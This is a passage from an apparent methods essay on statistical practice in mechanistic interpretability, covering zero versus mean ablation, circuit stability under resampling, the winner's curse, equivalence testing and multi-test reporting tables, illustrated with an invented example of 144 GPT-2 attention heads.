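| Mean counterfactual output | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual output | 88.9% | 1 |

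For the median component, replacing the output with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. The best constant does less damage than zeros or the mean by construction, but the size of the gap is an empirical finding. The ranking of components with zeros also agrees only moderately with the ranking under counterfactual replacement, so a study could name different heads as its near misses depending on which replacement it uses.

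Sometimes the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with their means, with standard deviations of about 6 across four subsamples of the data. A head's output on a prompt is its mean output plus a deviation specific to that prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The two should therefore agree when the mean is close to zero, which is probably the case here.

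*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from the two kinds of ablation in seven models, and its results fit this explanation. In five models, the mean activations were nearly zero and the two drops had a correlation of 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A team can therefore check the mean activations first to see whether the choice of ablation is likely to matter.

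*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation, partly because mean ablation barely separated two groups of heads in preliminary tests. Mean-ablating either group cut performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore treats large effects only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. But a weak separation is also a result, and a team that keeps only the ablation type with the clearer contrast is selecting on the outcome. It is better to give each type its own column and not average them, since they measure different things.

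### How small differences in effects become large differences in lists

Many studies score all the edges in a model and keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how stable such circuits are. They first computed exact patching effects on GPT-2 small, where an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be only about 5% of the mean.

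Most circuit searches use a faster approximation, however. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a component $c$ from the gradient of the score $L$, without running the patch:

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that if the gradient is near zero at the clean activation, the estimate is small no matter how much the activation matters. A near-zero approximated effect is therefore weaker evidence that a component is unimportant than a near-zero effect from real patching. Using this approximation, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

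They then used a refinement of this method to rerun the entire search on 100 bootstrap datasets for each task. They covered three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 between circuits from the bootstrap datasets, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 72 in common. It was 0.790 with new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Changing the method could reduce the overlap much further. On one task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration's circuit had an index of only 0.086 with the median circuit across seven configurations. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average of 0.8 under at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

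Some of this instability comes from the scoring method rather than the model. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each set. Their own gradient method follows each activation's actual path between the corrupted and clean input. Its circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more.

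In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analyst's choices on a much larger scale, running 15,840 combinations of settings for GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short standard statement of where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the disagreement by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the ablation type, 0.8 for the prompt variant and 0.1 for the seed, which selected the prompts.

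More than half of the combinations, 8,279, returned no circuit because nothing met the threshold. This happened in 13 of the 3,960 combinations that used the comprehensiveness metric and 3,083 of the 3,960 that used the sufficiency metric. Researchers have known a circuit for this task for years, so an empty list can evidently result from the choice of metric and threshold. Someone who saw only the empty list could not tell whether it had.

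However, a changed list doesn't prove that the mechanism has changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequency and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Mahale, by contrast, found that agreement between circuits' behaviour was close to chance. The most likely reason for the difference is that Mahale changed the method as well as the inputs, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method the same.

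### The spread of random controls is not a confidence interval

Reports often print a range for random control heads beside the measured effect, and readers can easily mistake that range for the effect's uncertainty. Huang's range of −0.130 to 0.163 nats, for example, contained the effects of 90% of the random sets of heads. It shows how much arbitrary sets differ from one another, whereas a confidence interval shows how far one head's average might move with new prompts.

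With 100 times as many independent prompts, head A's interval would shrink to between 0.21 and 0.23. The range for random heads would lose most of its measurement noise, but it would still include the true spread among heads, which more prompts can't reduce. Suppose 90% of random heads had effects between −0.05 and 0.25. Head A's effect would then be clearly above zero but unremarkable among random heads, and a report should give both ranges to show this.

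The control range also needs several draws, because a single random set can mislead, as one in Pythia 1B did in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026).

### Why the top of the ranking looks too good

Each of the 144 estimates may be unbiased and the largest of them still too high. Sorting favours heads that have large effects, but it also favours heads that were lucky with the prompts. Suppose that no head had any effect, and that all the estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 0.06. The largest of 144 would then average about 0.16 logits, and its ordinary 90% interval would run from 0.06 to 0.26. A team that looked only at this head would conclude that it had found something. (Heads share prompts, so real errors are correlated, which usually makes the bias somewhat smaller.)

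Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on language model leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's first score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. The bias is worst when samples are small and the leading candidates are nearly tied, as in a search where no head stands out.

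The same split works for heads. The team ranks them on one half of the prompts, then reports the leading heads' effects from the other half, so that chance results in the first half don't inflate the reported effects. Head A's interval of 0.12 to 0.32 is valid only if the team selected the head using prompts other than the 100 used for the estimate. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) goes further, using separate sets of prompts to choose the heads, build the replacement activations and measure the effect. The sets share no names or sentence templates.

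Splitting the prompts reduces precision; with 50 prompts instead of 100, head A's standard error would rise from 0.06 to about 0.085. The team can recover part of this loss by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, although the halves may select different heads. Xu and colleagues instead correct the bias with a bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the original sample and repeats the ranking each time. This correction reduced the average error for the top model from 2.38 to 0.73 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares such methods for randomised experiments, found that bootstrap corrections like this can overshoot when candidates are nearly tied, while splitting left almost no bias.

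The drop may be small or absent in any one study. Huang ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on each half of the prompts, and the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Mazaheri chose a layer using 20 instances, then compared its effects on those 20 plus 5 more with its effects on 55 instances not used in the selection. The main patching effect fell from 0.400 to 0.364, but a secondary one rose from 0.120 to 0.218.

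On average, the largest estimated effect exceeds the largest true effect. When no head passes, this bias is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong head, but it can exaggerate how close a head came to passing. A team that wants to write "no head passed, but head A came close" has picked head A for its high estimate, so it should first measure head A again on fresh prompts.

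## Showing that each component's effect is small

In a table of 144 effects and their intervals, a head whose interval includes zero may still have an effect. The effect may be negligible, or it may be substantial but the measurements too few or too noisy to reveal it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating such a result as evidence of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

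Head A's ablation effect on 100 prompts is 0.22 logits with a standard error of 0.06, which puts it 3.7 standard errors above zero. Had the team run only 25 prompts and found the same average, the standard error would be 0.12. The effect would then be 1.8 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.96 that a conventional test requires. The team would list head A as having no effect, purely because it had collected less data. By this logic a team can clear almost any head by using few enough prompts. (Some circuit tests have the same problem, because they count a failure to reject as a pass.)

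In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) reanalysed 876 estimates behind 135 claims of "no effect" in leading economics journals, and tested whether each estimate could rule out effects larger than a generous margin. Depending on the margin, 36–63% could not. Those effects may still be tiny, but the published data don't show that they are.

### Two one-sided tests

To show that an effect is small, the team assumes that it is large and checks whether the data rule that out. This requires an equivalence margin $\delta$, the smallest effect that would matter, which the team fixes before reading the data. In the running example the margin is 0.40 logits, or 10% of the total effect. If $\mu$ is the head's true average effect, the usual procedure tries to reject two hypotheses:

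$$H_0^{+}: \mu \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_0^{-}: \mu \le -\delta$$

The negative side matters because some heads work against a behaviour, so ablating them raises the score. The test statistics are

$$t^{+} = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{\mathrm{SE}} \qquad\qquad t^{-} = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

At the 5% level, the team rejects $H_0^{+}$ if $t^{+}$ is below −1.645 and $H_0^{-}$ if $t^{-}$ is above 1.645. It calls the effect small only if it rejects both, and it reports the larger of the two p-values. Daniël Lakens points out in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that both tests are ordinary t-tests against a value other than zero.

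For head A, $t^{+}$ is (0.22 − 0.40) / 0.06 = −3.0 and $t^{-}$ is (0.22 + 0.40) / 0.06 = 10.3. The larger of the two p-values is 0.001, so the team can conclude that the effect is below the margin. With 25 prompts, $t^{+}$ would be only −1.5 (p = 0.067), and the team could not conclude this.

Rearranging the two conditions shows that both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval lies inside $\pm\delta$, so the team can check the interval instead of computing test statistics. Head A's upper bound is 0.22 + 1.645 × 0.06 = 0.32, which is below 0.40. With 25 prompts the bound is 0.42, or 0.43 using the t-distribution, which is more accurate for so few prompts. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one tail. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, since the team must pass both and a true effect can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

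The standard error has to be right, however. With the larger standard error for 25 sentences in four wordings each, head A's upper bound would be 0.402, just over the margin. The same problem arose with real data in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training. One effect was below 0.4 standard deviations in a test that treated 195 probes as independent. But the probes came from only 75 prompts, and the bound no longer held when the test used prompts as the unit. The paper therefore rightly reports only that it failed to find the effect.

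### Four possible outcomes

Comparing the interval with both zero and the margin has four possible outcomes. The table shows head A and, for comparison, three more invented heads that are not among the 144.

| Head | Effect (SE) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Outcome at a margin of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison head 1 | 0.62 (0.08) | 0.49 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.78 | Large |
| Head A, 100 prompts | 0.22 (0.06) | 0.12 to 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.34 | Non-zero but below the margin |
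| Comparison head 2 | 0.03 (0.06) | −0.07 to 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.15 | Shown to be small |
| Comparison head 3 | 0.35 (0.08) | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.51 | Inconclusive |
| Head A, 25 prompts | 0.22 (0.12) | 0.02 to 0.42 | −0.02 to 0.46 | Inconclusive |

Comparison head 3 is the easiest to misreport. Its effect is clearly above zero and the team can't show that it is below the margin, but these results don't show that it is large, because an effect of 0.25 would fit the data as well as one of 0.45. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, warn against inferring a large effect from such results and require a separate test, in which the whole 95% interval must lie beyond the margin. They use the wider interval because an effect near zero can be wrongly declared large in either direction, so each direction gets half of the 5%.

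More prompts can resolve an inconclusive result, but the number needed depends heavily on how close the effect is to the margin. If head A's average stayed at 0.22, 31 prompts would bring its upper bound below the margin of 0.40. Comparison head 3 would need about 700. If a head's true effect were exactly 0.40, no number of prompts would reliably resolve the result.

### A bound on all 144 heads

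A team that found no passing component usually wants to make a claim about all of them, such as "no head has an ablation effect of 0.40 logits or more". This claim doesn't require a much stricter threshold when testing 144 heads, though researchers who know about multiple testing may expect it to.

The claim is false if even one head has an effect of at least 0.40. Suppose there is such a head, and call it $j$. The team makes the claim only if all 144 heads pass the equivalence test, so it can go wrong only if head $j$ passes:

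$$\Pr(\text{all 144 pass}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{head } j \text{ passes}) \;\le\; 0.05$$

The risk of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, regardless of how many heads there are or how their errors are correlated. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the general argument for this kind of test, called an intersection–union test. A search for heads that do have an effect is different, because a chance result for any one of the 144 heads is enough to produce a false discovery.

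The same reasoning gives a bound on the largest true effect. The team computes each head's upper bound and takes the largest:

$$U = \max_{h}\left(\bar d_h + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_h\right)$$

Whichever head truly has the largest effect, $U$ is at least as high as that head's own upper bound. So $U$ can be too low only if that head's own bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The team doesn't need to know which head it is. The winner's curse is no threat either, because the team keeps all 144 bounds and never singles out a head for its high estimate. (To bound the effects in both directions, it takes the end of each 90% interval that is further from zero, then the largest of these distances.)

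The head with the largest estimate may not have the largest upper bound. Suppose head A has the highest estimate of the 144 heads and an upper bound of 0.32. Head B has an estimate of only 0.14, but its effects vary widely between prompts, so its standard error is also 0.14 and its upper bound is 0.37. If no other head has a higher upper bound, the team can report that every head's ablation effect is below 0.37 logits.

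*Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (Li, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses the mirror image of this bound for clinical trials. To show that a treatment helps under every reasonable ranking of the outcomes, it takes the smallest of the individual lower limits. In simulations with six rankings and a permitted error rate of 2.5%, the test wrongly declared a benefit 2.3–2.5% of the time when only one ranking was unfavourable, but only 0.6–0.8% of the time when the true benefit was zero under all six. The method is therefore conservative when several components are tied for the most extreme effect, so the reported bound for tied heads tends to be somewhat too high.

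The claim gets harder to establish as the number of heads grows. Suppose all 144 heads have a true effect of zero, with independent errors and the same variation between prompts as head A. With 25 prompts, any one head has a 95% chance of an upper bound below 0.40, but the chance that all 144 do is about 0.1%. That chance rises to 86% with 50 prompts and exceeds 99.9% with 100. A team should do this calculation before running the study, because with 25 prompts the result would almost certainly be inconclusive even if every head's true effect were zero.

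The team needs to correct for multiple tests when some heads fail the equivalence test and it wants to name those that passed. If 20 heads had true effects of exactly 0.40, on average one would pass by chance and be listed as small. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 144 and raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.39. Head A's upper bound then becomes 0.42, so the team could no longer call its effect small, although the same data are sufficient for head A's part in the joint claim. Naming particular heads as large or non-zero also requires correction.

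*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) also distinguishes certifying a whole set from reporting on each member. The 144 ordinary bounds in the table are not guaranteed to all hold at once. On average, about seven will be lower than their heads' true effects.

### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how small a difference could be and still support the theory. In their example, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and researchers suspect that acid is the cause. Earlier work implies that halving the force would take a drop of about 0.3 pH units, so the researchers might set the margin at 0.1. A change smaller than 0.1 would be evidence that acid alone does not explain the loss of force.

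A hypothesis about heads can set the margin in the same way. The hypothesis that one head supplies most of the behaviour predicts an effect above 2.0 logits, so showing that every head's effect is below 0.40 refutes it, at least as a claim about ablation. But a margin of 0.40 can't test the hypothesis that 40 heads supply 0.1 logits each, because all 40 effects would count as small.

When the aim is to check an earlier finding, the margin can be based on the earlier study's sample size. Lakens describes the "small telescopes" approach, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a study with 20 observations, this is 0.358 standard deviations. Head A's standard deviation is 0.6 logits, so the margin would be 0.21 logits. Head A's interval runs from 0.12 to 0.32, which is entirely below the earlier margin of 0.40 but includes 0.21, so the result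 is inconclusive at the smaller margin.

Other studies base the margin on noise. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe on ten models and set the margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance it had measured. Such a margin is easy to justify with data, but it reflects the precision of the measurement rather than the size of effect that would matter, so noisier measurements would lead to a wider margin.

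A margin defined as a share of the total effect moves with the data if the team estimates the total effect of 4.0 logits from the same 100 prompts. To avoid this, the team can use other prompts to fix the margin at 0.40 in advance. Or it can compute $d_i - 0.1\,T_i$ for each prompt, where $T_i$ is the total effect on prompt $i$, and test whether the average is below zero, which accounts for the uncertainty in both quantities. Lakens prefers margins in raw units for a similar reason, because converting a margin from standard deviations requires a standard deviation estimated from the data.

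### The objection that margins are arbitrary

Two competent teams could choose margins of 0.20 and 0.40 for the same heads and reach different verdicts. A team could also choose the margin that gives the verdict it wants, which Fitzgerald calls "ROPE-hacking", after the region of practical equivalence. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) gives the example of a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5, which passes if the team then chooses a margin of 0.51. A similar choice would work for any data, so the test's error rate is uncontrolled.

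Fixing the margin in advance prevents this, but the margin can still be a poor choice. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran, which met their pre-set margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. Advisers to the US drug regulator then judged the margin too generous. The regulator refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage.

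Tomek and colleagues reply that the subjectivity "is not a flaw", because stating and justifying the margin opens it to scrutiny. This is a fair answer, since leaving the margin unstated is usually worse. A bare claim that a head has no effect still depends on some idea of what is too small to matter, but readers can't see it. To counter hacking, Fitzgerald proposes asking independent experts for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful and combining their answers.

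A team can also show how much the verdict depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text between the parts of a language model, using three margins for the difference in loss (the model's average prediction error). At 0.02, five of ten pairs were equivalent, and at 0.03 and 0.05 all ten were. To check that the test could fail, the paper included a different kind of router, whose loss was 0.033 below that of the best comparable design. The 90% interval for this difference, −0.041 to −0.025, did not fit inside the 0.03 margin.

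### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

The verdicts at three margins can be replaced by a single number, the smallest margin at which the effect would pass. For one head this is

$$\hat\delta = |\bar d| + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$$

For head A, the data exclude effects larger than 0.32, so readers can see that an effect of 0.40 is ruled out but one of 0.20 is not.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a null result by stating how small the effect was. The study altered the internal activations of open-weight language models, asked the models whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing was altered. It measured the difference with AUROC, the probability that a report from an altered run indicates a change more strongly than a report from a sham run, counting ties as half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs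 from two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, which is 0.07 percentage points above the chance level of 0.5.

There were so many pairs that the interval for a closely related measure excluded chance, so a conventional test would have led to the conclusion that the models could detect the changes. Ferrara instead reports how large the advantage could be. The data exclude an advantage of 0.15 percentage points at p < 0.0001, 0.125 at p < 0.01 and 0.11 at p < 0.05, but not 0.10 (p = 0.081). An advantage of that size would be useless for monitoring a model. The null result is also credible because a model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs under the same procedure.

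But these bounds cover only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs in which an answer could not be parsed. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change, which is also defensible, reversed the sign of the estimate and moved it by about 32 times its original size. The bound of 0.15 is only about twice the estimate, so this choice changed the result by far more than the uncertainty the bound covers. The bound of 0.37 on head effects is also limited, since it holds for only one type of ablation and one behaviour score.

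When a paper doesn't give an upper bound on an effect, readers can often compute one from its confidence interval. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether giving two versions of an AI reviewer the same facts would close the gap between their scores. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. Dividing half the width of that interval by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.050. The one-sided 95% upper bound is then 0.060 + 1.645 × 0.050, or about 0.14, which agrees with the 0.143 that Zhang and Yang report. They call such figures exclusion bounds, a useful name because it doesn't imply that anyone decided beforehand that 0.143 was negligible.

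Statisticians disagree about how to interpret these bounds. Campbell and Gustafson stress that a result always passes at its tightest margin, so passing there is not evidence of anything. They also cite an argument that repeating the experiment would confirm the claim at that margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, accept that this is not a controlled test but reject the need for one. The bound exceeds the true effect with 95% probability, as is usual for a confidence limit, and people who disagree about how large an effect matters can all use it. They argue that reporting a verdict at a fixed margin is better only if a decision depends on that margin.

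Readers of an interpretability paper rarely share one threshold, so the team should lead with the bound of 0.37 and add the verdict at its pre-set margin. It must still choose the confidence level in advance. Koobs and Koning show that the guarantee no longer holds if someone computes bounds at many levels and then picks the most attractive, and they develop a different kind of bound for that purpose. Ferrara's list of several levels is informative, but a reader can't pick one afterwards and treat it as if it had been fixed in advance.

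### Small effects alone, a large effect together

Even with a perfect bound on each head's effect, we would know little about what the heads do together. Small effects can add up to the whole behaviour, as with the 40 heads that supply 0.1 logits each.

When heads can replace one another, even effects of exactly zero can hide a large joint effect. Suppose two heads, X and Y, each either carry the right name (1) or don't (0), and the behaviour score above its corrupted value is

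$$M(x, y) = 4 \times \max(x, y)$$

On a clean prompt, both heads carry the name and the score is 4. Ablating X alone leaves $M(0,1) = 4$, so its effect is zero, and by symmetry so is Y's. Ablating both gives $M(0,0) = 0$, a loss of all 4 logits. With unlimited prompts and no noise, the team would prove that each head's ablation effect is zero, yet the pair would still be responsible for the whole behaviour. A bound on single-head effects, however tight, therefore does not bound the effect of a group.

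Patching in would detect this pair, since $M(1,0) = 4$, but both tests can miss a group of three heads. Suppose the score is 4 when at least two of the three carry the name, and 0 otherwise. Ablating any one head in the clean run leaves two, so the score stays at 4. Restoring any one head in the corrupted run gives only one, so the score stays at 0. Each head has zero effect in both tests, yet ablating any two removes the behaviour completely.

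## Tables that show which tests each component passed

Every head's ablation effect, including head A's, is below the pass threshold of 0.40 logits. But head A does much better on another of the team's four tests, where copying its clean activation into the corrupted run restores 0.50 logits. A report can show mixed results in a table with a row for each component and a column for each test. Head A's row is below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

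| Head | Ablation (threshold 0.40) | Patching in (threshold 0.40) | Specificity (threshold 0.10) | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32), bounded fail | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58), pass | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.19), inconclusive | Invalid |

The standard errors are 0.06 for ablation, 0.05 for patching in and 0.08 for specificity. Specificity here is the head's ablation effect on the behaviour minus its ablation effect on a control task (0.22 − 0.16).

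### Four states for each cell

A result is a pass if its whole interval lies above the threshold, and a bounded fail if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive. A result is invalid if the test failed its own checks.

A table of ticks and crosses would give head A one tick and three crosses, hiding the different causes of the crosses. The ablation effect is too small to pass. The specificity measurement is too noisy to settle the question, but about 1,080 prompts would be enough if the average stayed at 0.06. The replication test did not work, and more prompts of the same kind would not fix it.

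Even when the statistics are good, a table should separate failed tests from inconclusive ones. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) certifies a claim only when the lower confidence bound reaches the threshold, and labels everything else "not certified". That label covers two different results at a 90% threshold. In one experiment, simplified versions of a small image classifier had to agree with the original under strong interventions. The best version agreed 68.9% of the time, with a margin of 4.6 points, so the whole interval is below 90% and the result is a bounded fail. In another, restoring three heads in GPT-2 small recovered 96.4% of the name-completion behaviour, but the simpler of two interval methods gave a margin of about 7 points, so the interval includes 90% and the result is inconclusive. The tighter method cut that margin to about half a point and turned the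 result into a pass, so a table should also state how the team computed its intervals.

The threshold needs to be well above zero. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured the effects of 1,600 heads on a model's decisions about patients' notes. Even where the model had nothing to decide, 309 heads had effects significantly above zero and 282 significantly below it. Fixing the threshold in advance stops researchers from quietly replacing a claim that missed it with a weaker one that passes, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues.

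Each cell should keep its estimate, because a bounded fail doesn't always mean a small effect. If ablating a head raised the score by 0.6 logits, its interval would also lie wholly below 0.40. (This is why the two one-sided tests for small effects check both ends of the interval.)

### When a whole column is invalid

The model does not show the behaviour on the rephrased prompts, so the whole replication column is invalid, including head A's result. None of the 144 heads could therefore have passed all four tests. The planted effects did not reveal this problem because a planted vector raises the logit difference on any clean prompt, whether or not the model shows the behaviour there.

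"None of 144 heads passed all four tests" is therefore true but uninformative. The team should report only the three valid tests. No head passes all three, since every head's ablation effect is below 0.37 logits, but this result is due to the heads rather than the invalid test.

*ObserverBench* (2026) describes a team that caught a similar problem early. Its protocol for a copying task required Qwen, an open-weight language model, to choose the right word out of three candidates at least 95% of the time. Qwen reached 92.97%, so the team stopped the run before opening any results on attention heads, rather than lower the requirement. The next protocol used only prompts on which Qwen already preferred the right word by a clear margin, and about 85% of new prompts qualified. Filtering is a sound repair, but it narrows the claim to prompts that pass the filter. On unfiltered prompts, Qwen ranked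 the right word first among all possible words only 24.45% of the time. The team in the running example could filter its rephrased prompts in the same way if it said so and enough prompts were left.

### What it costs to require every pass

Suppose each of the four tests has 60% power, meaning that it gives a real component a pass 60% of the time. For an ablation test with a standard error of 0.06, this corresponds to a true effect of about 0.51 logits, which is comfortably above the threshold. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that a real component passes all four, and the chance that three real components all fail to, are

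$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13 \qquad\qquad (1 - 0.13)^3 \approx 0.66$$

If a model contained three real components, a strict rule that requires a component to pass all four tests would return an empty list two times out of three. Raising the power of each test to 95% would raise a real component's chance of passing all four to 81%, but would require about three times as many prompts.

The same problem arises in medical trials. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* explains that regulators require drugs for some disorders, including migraine and Alzheimer's disease, to show an effect on several outcomes. If a trial has two independent outcomes and 80% power on each, an effective drug succeeds on both only 64% of the time.

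Tests on the same prompts are rarely independent, because an unlucky set of prompts can lower several results at once. The next table repeats the calculation for correlated tests, assuming normally distributed errors, the same correlation between every pair of tests, and independent results for the three components.

| Correlation between tests | One real component passes all four | Three real components all fail to pass |
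|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 6% |

When the test results are positively correlated, fewer components fail the strict rule, but the rule can also be less useful. If the four tests measure nearly the same thing, passing all of them is hardly better evidence than passing one. Negative correlation can lower the chance of passing all four below 13%, even to zero.

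A rule based on intervals is also stricter than one based on estimates. A head whose true effect equals the 0.40 threshold would pass about half the time if only its estimate had to exceed the threshold, but 5% of the time if the whole interval had to. A team that switches to intervals should therefore re-estimate its detection rates.

### Why a strict rule needs no correction for the number of tests

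The strict rule protects well against false positives, for the same reason that the joint claim about all 144 heads needed no correction. A head that has three of the required roles but isn't specific to the behaviour will pass the specificity test at most 5% of the time, so it will pass all four tests no more often than that.

For a head with none of the roles, the false-positive rate across four independent tests is far lower, at 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* gives 0.000625 for two independent outcomes, each tested at 2.5%. If a team relaxed each test because this rate is so low, the rule would no longer test for all four roles. At a level of 0.47 per test, a head with no role would still pass all four only 5% of the time, but a head with three strong roles and no fourth would pass 47% of the time.

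The protection covers the number of tests but not the number of heads. If the team had used these prompts to pick head A from all 144 heads, a Bonferroni correction would reduce head A's lower bound on the patching-in test to 0.33, and the result would change from a pass to inconclusive.

Searching over circuits also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) verifies a circuit only if it passes both a necessity test and a sufficiency test. It tries circuits of increasing size and reports the smallest that passes. This is a sensible way to find a compact circuit, but each additional size tried adds to that risk.

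Excluding a component does require a correction for the number of tests. One bounded fail is enough to exclude it, so every extra test is another chance to exclude a real component by mistake. With four tests, the risk can reach 20% for a component whose true effects are all exactly at the thresholds. Dividing the 5% error rate by four raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.24 and head A's upper bound for ablation from 0.32 to 0.35. The bound is still below the 0.40 threshold, so the strict rule excludes head A.

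### Why the number of passes is a poor score

Reducing the table to a score, such as one out of four for head A (or one out of three if the invalid test doesn't count), can mislead because three of the four tests depend on ablation. The specificity measure starts from the same 0.22 logits as the ablation test, and replication repeats the measurement on other prompts. A head with a large ablation effect could therefore score three without passing the patching test, while a head with an equally large patching effect might score only one.

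Adding up the measurements themselves causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues searched for heads using the average of removal and recovery, and compared their search with a simpler selection method. For the prompts with all the C symbols first, the heads from the simpler method removed 70.4% of the effect and scored 0.648 on recovery, a total of 1.352. The heads from their search removed 65.5% and scored 0.759, a total of 1.414. Their total was higher even though removal was further below its 85% threshold. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting each score against its own threshold.

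The strongest claim the results support is usually a better summary than a number. Huang ranks causal claims from correlation up to a full account of what a component does. The five GPT-2 heads reach the middle of this scale because they beat matched controls but were not shown to be specific to copying. A fair one-line summary of head A is that restoring its clean activation recovers 0.50 of the 4.0 logits, while its ablation effect is below 0.40.

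### When ablation and patching disagree

Head A fails the ablation test but passes the patching test. The reason may be redundancy, where other heads compensate when head A is removed. But the two tests can also give different results when no head compensates for another and each adds its own amount to the score.

Let $c(x)$ be the amount that a head adds to the score on prompt $x$, and $c_r$ the amount that its replacement output adds during ablation. Then

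$$\text{ablation effect} = c(\text{clean}) - c_r \qquad\qquad \text{patching effect} = c(\text{clean}) - c(\text{corrupted})$$

The ablation and patching effects are equal only if the replacement adds as much as the head's output on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the team replaces head A's output with its average over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts. This average adds an amount halfway between what the clean and corrupted outputs add, so the ablation effect should be half the patching effect, or 0.25 logits. The measured ablation effect is 0.22 logits with a standard error of 0.06, so the choice of replacement could explain the whole disagreement.

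The team can check this by copying head A's corrupted activation into the clean run. If the components' effects are additive, the score should fall by 0.50. A much smaller fall would suggest that head A's effect depends on the other components.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general result for an idealised model. The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values on two inputs, whereas the effect of ablating it depends on its value on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. In one construction, patching any single component reverses the model's decision, but ablating one moves the score only half as far as needed to reverse it.

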